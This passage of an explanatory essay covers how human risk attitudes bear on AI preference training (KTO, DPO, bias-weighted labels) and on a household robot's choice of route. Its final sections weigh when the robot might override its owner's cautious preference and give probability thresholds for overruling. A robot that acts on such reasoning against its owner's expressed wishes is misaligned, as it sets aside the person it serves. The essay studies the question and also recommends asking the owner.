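Replacing the value curve with a straight line cut the GSM8K score to 42.0% and the score on a set of harder reasoning problems from 52.6% to 6.1%. However, the curve may help for reasons unrelated to human psychology. Examples that fall where it is nearly flat have almost no effect on training, so mislabelled answers do less damage. Giving bad examples twice the weight of good ones, which is close to the loss aversion measured in 1992, lowered the two scores to 47.0% and 30.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought people almost certainly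 judge text by a different value function from the one they use for money.

### Later comparisons

KTO has not consistently kept its early advantage. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models of four sizes with the same software and data but different training objectives. The table shows their GSM8K scores.

| Parameters | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.97% | 33.81% |
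| 1.5 billion | 49.08% | 51.15% |
| 3 billion | 14.44% | 15.31% |
| 7 billion | 83.85% | 80.21% |

The scores at 3 billion parameters are low because the models often gave answers in the wrong format. In a larger test at 1.5 billion parameters, Li ran 20 versions of DPO, counting the original and KTO, five times each. None of the others was significantly better than the original. The significance test was so strict that a 4.1-point lead for one variant did not count as significant, so it could have missed moderate improvements. The preference pairs came from a model's own answers to mathematics problems, so the results don't establish whether KTO suits human raters.

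Other sources report similar results for instruction following. *ConfPO* (2025) lists KTO among many methods that show no consistent advantage over DPO. In *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares its last author with KTO, a judge model's length-adjusted preference rate over a fixed baseline was 17.4% for the KTO-trained model's answers and 18.1% for the DPO-trained model's. KTO remains useful when the only data are labels marking answers as good or bad, but these results give little reason to think that its value curve describes raters better.

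*Humanline* also adds the probability weighting that KTO left out. Liu and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how often a language model produces extremely good or bad text. Their method ignores a word during an update if training has made it less than 0.22 times or more than 4.48 times as probable as it is under the reference model. It also refreshes the reference model regularly, whereas standard KTO keeps the original throughout.

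These changes raised KTO's score from 17.4% to 22.2%, about the same as training on fresh answers from the model itself. But most of the improvement came from refreshing the reference model. The rest came from the limits on word probabilities, the part derived from probability weighting. Similar limits were already common in RLHF to keep training stable.

The derivation also applies the 1992 weighting function outside the range of probabilities, 5% to 95%, for which Tversky and Kahneman endorsed it. It uses the function on the probability of a whole answer, which is usually far below one in a million. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the distortion has the same shape for text as for money, and they did not measure it in people.

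### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

KTO applies one value curve to everyone's labels. Horter and colleagues instead lower θ for comparisons that look biased. Their judge, a language model, estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

θ = 1 / [1 + exp(−s·(t − D))]

where t is the level of suspicion at which θ falls to one half, and s sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, t was 0.40 and s was 30. A comparison with a 20% chance of bias therefore keeps a θ of almost 1, while one with a 50% chance gets about 0.05.

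The researchers used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 kinds of bias, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. They simulated people's choices instead of collecting them from human raters, preferring the biased answer three times as often as the unbiased one.

After training with θ fixed at 1, the language model chose the unbiased answer in about 1.7% of cases, down from 42.4% before training. Other fixed values did no better, because they treated biased and unbiased comparisons alike. With the adjusted θ, the model chose the unbiased answer in 67.6% of cases. At the start of training, a comparison's influence on the scores is proportional to its θ, so one unbiased choice with a θ of 1 outweighs three biased ones with a θ of 0.05.

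The method therefore needs some people to choose well. The figure fell to 53.5% when biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones by five to one, a ratio close to the 84% majority in the cup-stacking task.

The method also needs a judge that can recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed θ. For the four that the judge identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those.

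Little of this evidence concerns attitudes to risk. A smaller test set covered eight biases, including anchoring on an initial figure, the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Several of the eight are errors in reasoning about probability, but none is a tendency to overweight a known risk. The main result is an average over 29 biases, so it does not show how well the method would handle risk aversion.

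Applying the method to risk attitudes would also require deciding which choices are biased. The bank teller question has a right answer, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But a rater who prefers the clinic answer may be overweighting a 1% risk or may dread the illness more than most people do, and the judge has only the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice to tell which.

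## Whether departures from expected utility are mistakes or preferences

Whether a person's cautious choice is a mistake or a preference matters most when a robot acts on that person's behalf, because the robot should correct a mistake but respect a preference.

Suppose a household robot carries dishes to the table. The fast route has a 1% chance of breaking the dish, while the slow route is safe but takes 3 minutes longer. To the owner, a broken dish is as bad as 100 minutes of waiting, so the risk on the fast route is as bad as 1 minute of waiting on average. But the owner weights the 1% chance as if it were 4%, which makes the risk feel as bad as 4 minutes of waiting. So when the owner carries a dish, they take the slow route.

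The robot should therefore expect to meet the owner on the slow route, whatever the reason for the extra weight. It is less clear which route the robot itself should take, because the fast route saves 2 minutes per trip on average but is 1 minute worse under the owner's weighting.

### The fourfold pattern without any risk

Some departures from expected utility are hard to defend as preferences. In the problem about a disease that threatened 600 lives, for example, choices reversed when only the wording changed. Overweighting a small chance is harder to classify, because any choice between gambles is consistent with some attitude to risk.

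In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for the same behaviour in tasks that do have a right answer. In one task, participants saw 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100, or $22.50 for certain. Participants chose between the boxes and a series of sure amounts, which showed how much they valued the boxes.

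Anyone who values the mirror at less than $22.50 is giving up money, whatever their attitude to risk. Yet the 184 people in the main experiment valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They undervalued sets in which most boxes contained $25 and overvalued sets in which most boxes were empty. They also exaggerated small losses and understated large ones.

The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. A person shows loss aversion in a mirror if, for example, they refuse a set of 50 boxes containing $14 and 50 containing a loss of $10, even though the set pays the average of the boxes, $2, for certain. People who made larger errors of this kind in mirrors also departed further from the average payoff in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

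Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from shortcuts people use because valuing a lottery takes effort. Simpler arithmetic made little difference, so he thinks the effort lies mainly in setting up the problem. He does not deny that people have risk preferences, but argues that the patterns these shortcuts produce should not count when deciding what is good for someone. On this view, the household robot should use the true probability of 1% and take the fast route.

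Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found other evidence for the mistake view in 2022. Participants in their experiment generally wanted their choices to follow axioms such as independence. When the researchers showed them that their own choices broke an axiom, many changed the choices instead of giving up the axiom.

### Whether the participants understood the task

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

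In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants also gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a smaller chance of $25 above a larger one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the figure was still 12.4%.

Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. Suppose 30% of participants choose a value at random between $0 and $25, and everyone else answers correctly. The average valuation of a mirror worth $2.50 will be $5.50, and the average for one worth $22.50 will be $19.50. People who answer carelessly in both tasks will also make answers in the two tasks correlate. Banki and colleagues added this point in the revision that Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, used another test of coherence and likewise found that people who passed it valued mirrors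 much closer to their true worth.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objected to the use of medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the true values in the direction of prospect theory, and every departure was statistically significant. About three-quarters of the individual errors went in that direction. The correlation between mirror and lottery valuations remained about as strong.

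He added that the questions were meant to teach the task. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Counting everyone who made even a single error as confused therefore overstates how many participants were still confused when the experiment began.

The medians and the averages are compatible, because most of the careful participants priced a typical mirror correctly and the rest usually erred in the same direction. But random answers also shift the averages in that direction, so the averages alone can't show that people used the same shortcut for mirrors and lotteries. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea responds that he designed the mirrors to detect careless or random valuation, among other behaviours. That leaves open how common such valuation was in other experiments, though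 the lower rate of incoherent answers in earlier studies suggests that it was less common there.

Random answers also can't explain large majorities in a choice between two options, such as the 84% who chose the stable tower in the cup-stacking task. In two-option versions of the mirror experiment, George Wu found that people treated mirrors and lotteries very differently, while Ferdinand Vieider found almost no difference.

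Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce the pattern but argues that it may still be part of people's risk preferences even if they also show it without risk. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general principles of perception, such as sensitivity to changes, and expected similar effects in riskless choices. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain probability weighting but does not replace it.

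Part of this dispute is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for a ranking that reflects what is good for the person, while economists usually mean whatever a person's choices reveal. Oprea and Wakker both think a robot should expect people to distort probabilities, and neither defends the distortion as rational. Wakker recommends estimating the distortion and removing it to find what the person really wants. Lipman and colleagues used this method to correct their students' health valuations. The household robot would learn that avoiding a broken dish is worth 100 minutes to the person, then combine that value with the true probability of 1%.

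### Three tests that disagree

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of detecting improvable choices, using experiments in which more than 4,000 people made over 74,000 decisions. A choice counts as improvable here if a helper with the same goals and information, but perfect powers of calculation, would choose differently. A shortcut that saves effort can therefore be sensible for the person and still be improvable by a robot.

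In the risky tasks, people chose between a certain payment and a chance of $30. The certain payment was $1 more than the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half, so someone who maximised the average would take the certain payment half the time. Other tasks multiplied both options' probabilities of paying by 0.2 to test for the common-ratio effect. In riskless versions, each option paid a fixed amount that people had to calculate.

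In one test of whether people understand their options, participants filled in a table of the possible payments and their probabilities before each choice. They took the certain payment 75% of the time when they filled in the table correctly, compared with 67% when they made an error. The common-ratio effect was also larger when the table was correct, at 15 percentage points against 8. Misunderstanding the odds therefore does not explain the caution. However, this test misses some mistakes, since people who had filled in the table correctly made about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks.

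Another test is to ask people how confident they are in their choices. When they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they took the certain payment only 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. Taken at face value, this means the riskier choices are the ones that need correcting.

But low confidence may not mean that people suspect a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, participants most often explained their low confidence by saying that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, asked 206 people what they meant by this reason. Of the responses that ranked it highest, 74% indicated that the unknown payoff made it hard to tell which option was best. This supports using confidence to measure how difficult a choice is, but people don't necessarily make mistakes when a choice is difficult.

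The third test, pattern matching, follows Oprea's approach of looking for the same behaviour in riskless tasks. The results initially suggested that caution was a mistake, because people also favoured the simpler payment when neither option involved risk. The table shows the results as the researchers reduced confusion. The "ratio gap" is the percentage of choices that went to the safer option before both probabilities, or the corresponding numbers in the riskless tasks, were multiplied by 0.2, minus the percentage afterwards.

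| Condition | Safe choice, real risk | Ratio gap, real risk | "Safe" choice, no risk | Ratio gap, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tables completed after all choices | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| table completed before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| table completed before each choice, and the person recognised that there was no risk | – | – | 53% | 4 |
| boxes-style display, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |

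The last row uses a display like Oprea's and counts only the first block of tasks. In the riskless tasks, the behaviour nearly disappears once people realise there is no risk, while in the risky tasks most of it remains. Many people had apparently mistaken a riskless task for a risky one and applied their usual attitude to risk. Some of the remaining errors seem to come from people who distrusted their own arithmetic and avoided the option that required it.

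These results undermine one argument that caution is a mistake, but they don't prove that it is a preference, because real risks may be hard to evaluate in ways that no riskless task reproduces. Mistakes could also make people take more risk than they prefer. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a cautious person might maximise the average payoff because that is easier than working out how much the risk bothers them.

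They also argue that no evidence could prove that a person has the wrong goal if that person understands the consequences and calculates correctly. A robot can show its owner that dishes break less often than the owner thinks, but no experiment can show that the owner should care less about the worst case.

### Weighing a gamble as a whole

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that caring about the worst case can be rational. In expected utility theory, a person decides how much each outcome is worth, and the outcome's probability determines how much that value counts. Buchak thinks people must also decide how to trade a guaranteed minimum against the chance of something better. Two people can agree on the value and probability of every outcome and still reasonably make this trade differently.

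Her formula for a gamble with two outcomes is

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a curve that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the person gives less weight to the chance of improving on the minimum than expected utility does. Extended to more outcomes, this calculation is the cumulative weighting that Quiggin proposed, but Buchak offers it as a theory of rational choice.

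The theory allows the Allais choices. Suppose r(p) = p², and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. A certain $1 million has a value of 1. The alternative offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million, including a 10% chance of $5 million, so its value is slightly lower, at 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second choice, an 11% chance of $1 million has a value of 0.0121 and a 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.02. The person therefore takes the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, as most people do.

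The dish's owner could follow the same theory. With r(p) = p⁴, a 99% chance of a safe delivery gets a weight of about 0.961, so the fast route is as bad as 3.9 minutes of waiting. The owner knows the chance of breakage is 1% and still prefers the 3-minute detour. A robot that respects this attitude should take the slow route.

This defence does not cover every departure from expected utility. A person who wrongly believes that 4% of dishes break is still mistaken under Buchak's theory. The theory also applies to the outcomes themselves, so it does not justify choices that change when someone describes a gain as a smaller loss.

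### Independence and exploitable choices

The standard objection to departures from expected utility starts from the fact that only one outcome of a gamble happens. Milk can make coffee better because a person has both together, but a dish cannot arrive both broken and intact. If it arrives intact, the fact that it might have broken doesn't seem to make the delivery worse. Wakker cites this argument, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, as the reason the independence axiom is rational for risk.

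Buchak answers that the person has to choose before knowing which outcome will happen, so they are choosing the whole gamble, and its minimum and spread are properties of the whole. The central question is whether those properties can matter in themselves or only through the outcomes they lead to.

Defenders of expected utility can also count the owner's feelings as part of the outcomes. If the owner would blame themselves for breaking a dish on a route they knew was risky, that breakage might be as bad as 400 minutes instead of 100, and the slow route would then have the higher expected utility. But if a theorist can add a feeling to the outcomes whenever a choice breaks the axioms, expected utility no longer rules out any choice.

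A different objection is that people who violate independence can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage that pays $100. They prefer a 20% chance of $130 to a 25% chance of $100, so they pay $1 to replace the second-stage prize with an 80% chance of $130. If they reach that stage, they prefer a certain $100 to the gamble and pay another $1 to change back. They finish with $98 instead of $100, or lose $1 instead of nothing if they never reach the second stage.

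Someone who foresees the second exchange can refuse the first, though this means giving up a plan they prefer. Someone who sticks to their original plan pays only once and gets the gamble they wanted, though they have to refuse the second exchange when they would prefer to accept it. Neither loses money for nothing. In Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game, most people chose the certain prize before the game began, so they might not have paid for the first exchange. The objection is therefore stronger against a person who neither looks ahead nor keeps to a plan than against Buchak's theory as a whole.

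Repeated risks pose a more practical problem. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2017 that Buchak's theory is meant for a person's prospects as a whole, while the examples that make it attractive involve one gamble at a time. Considering many trips together instead of one can reverse the household robot's decision. Over 100 trips, the slow route takes 300 extra minutes, while the fast route breaks one dish on average, which is as bad as 100 extra minutes. If the owner applies r(p) = p⁴ to the total number of broken dishes, the fast route is as bad as about 206 extra minutes, still less than 300. An owner who prefers the slow route for a single trip should therefore prefer the fast one for all hundred.

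### Noisy perception of numbers

In a third account, the person's goals are ordinary and the distortion comes from how the brain represents numbers. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed in 2021 that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, as they do brightness or length, and correct for this by shifting each estimate towards the amounts they usually encounter. This reduces their average error but makes large amounts seem closer to small ones than they are.

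In their model, the perceived ratio between two amounts is, on average, the true ratio raised to a power below 1. If the power is 0.8, $130 seems 1.23 times as large as $100 instead of 1.3 times. An 80% chance of $130 then seems worth about $99, so the person takes a certain $100 slightly more often than not. A utility curve with an exponent of 0.8 would give the same average comparison, but in this model the person values every dollar equally. Because only the ratio matters, the model can predict caution over small sums without the absurd consequences that Rabin derived from a utility curve over wealth.

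Noise in the amounts alone can't explain the common-ratio effect, because dividing both probabilities by four leaves the comparison unchanged. Other noise models add noise to the probabilities, and Oprea lists several that can produce the fourfold pattern.

The dish has a 1% chance of breaking, so the odds of a breakage are 1 to 99, and their natural logarithm is −4.6. If the owner moves this logarithm 31% of the way towards zero, its value at even odds, it becomes −3.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. The same adjustment turns 99% into 96% and leaves 50% unchanged.

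This adjustment isn't a mistake in the usual sense, because it makes the best use of an imprecise sense of the probability if the person's idea of a typical risk is accurate. But a robot that can count breakages doesn't need it. Enke and Graeber similarly suggest that some departures from expected utility reflect imperfect information and are neither mistakes nor unusual preferences. This account supports the fast route for the household robot, provided that the robot's estimate of 1% is reliable and the owner doesn't know about something it has missed, such as a cat that sleeps in the hall.

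### Which route the robot should take

The table applies each view to the owner who prefers the slow route, assuming that a broken dish really is as bad as 100 minutes.

| View | Why 1% counts as 4% | Route for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| mistake (Oprea, Wakker) | a shortcut or a bias | fast |
| Buchak, one trip at a time | concern about the worst case | slow |
| Buchak, 100 trips together | concern about the worst case | fast |
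| noisy perception | an imprecise reading of the odds | fast, if the robot's estimate is better |
| Bernheim and colleagues | unknown without further evidence | slow, unless the owner has misunderstood something |

The last row applies their argument that wrongly classing a choice as improvable is worse than missing one that is improvable. They call for a high standard of proof before anyone overrules a person's free choice.

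A robot that is unsure whether the owner's caution is a mistake or a preference can compare the harm from each possible error. Respecting a mistake wastes 2 minutes per trip, while overriding a preference leaves the owner 1 minute worse off by their own weighting. If a minute counts the same in both cases, the robot should take the fast route when the chance that the caution is a mistake is above one-third. If the detour takes only 1.5 minutes, the threshold rises to five-sixths, because respecting a mistake then wastes only half a minute and overriding a preference leaves the owner 2.5 minutes worse off. Both thresholds would be higher for an owner who dislikes being overruled.

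It would usually be better for the robot to ask the owner how many dishes in a hundred they expect it to break. If the owner says four, the robot can give the true figure. If the owner says one, they may still be reacting to an imprecise sense of how small 1% is, or they may care about the worst case, and this question can't distinguish the two.

The robot could more usefully ask the owner to choose between 300 extra minutes and about one broken dish over all hundred trips. The fast route is the better choice under the mistake view, the noisy-perception view and Buchak's theory applied to the whole series. If the owner still wants the slow route, the robot should reconsider its assumption that a broken dish is only as bad as losing 100 minutes.
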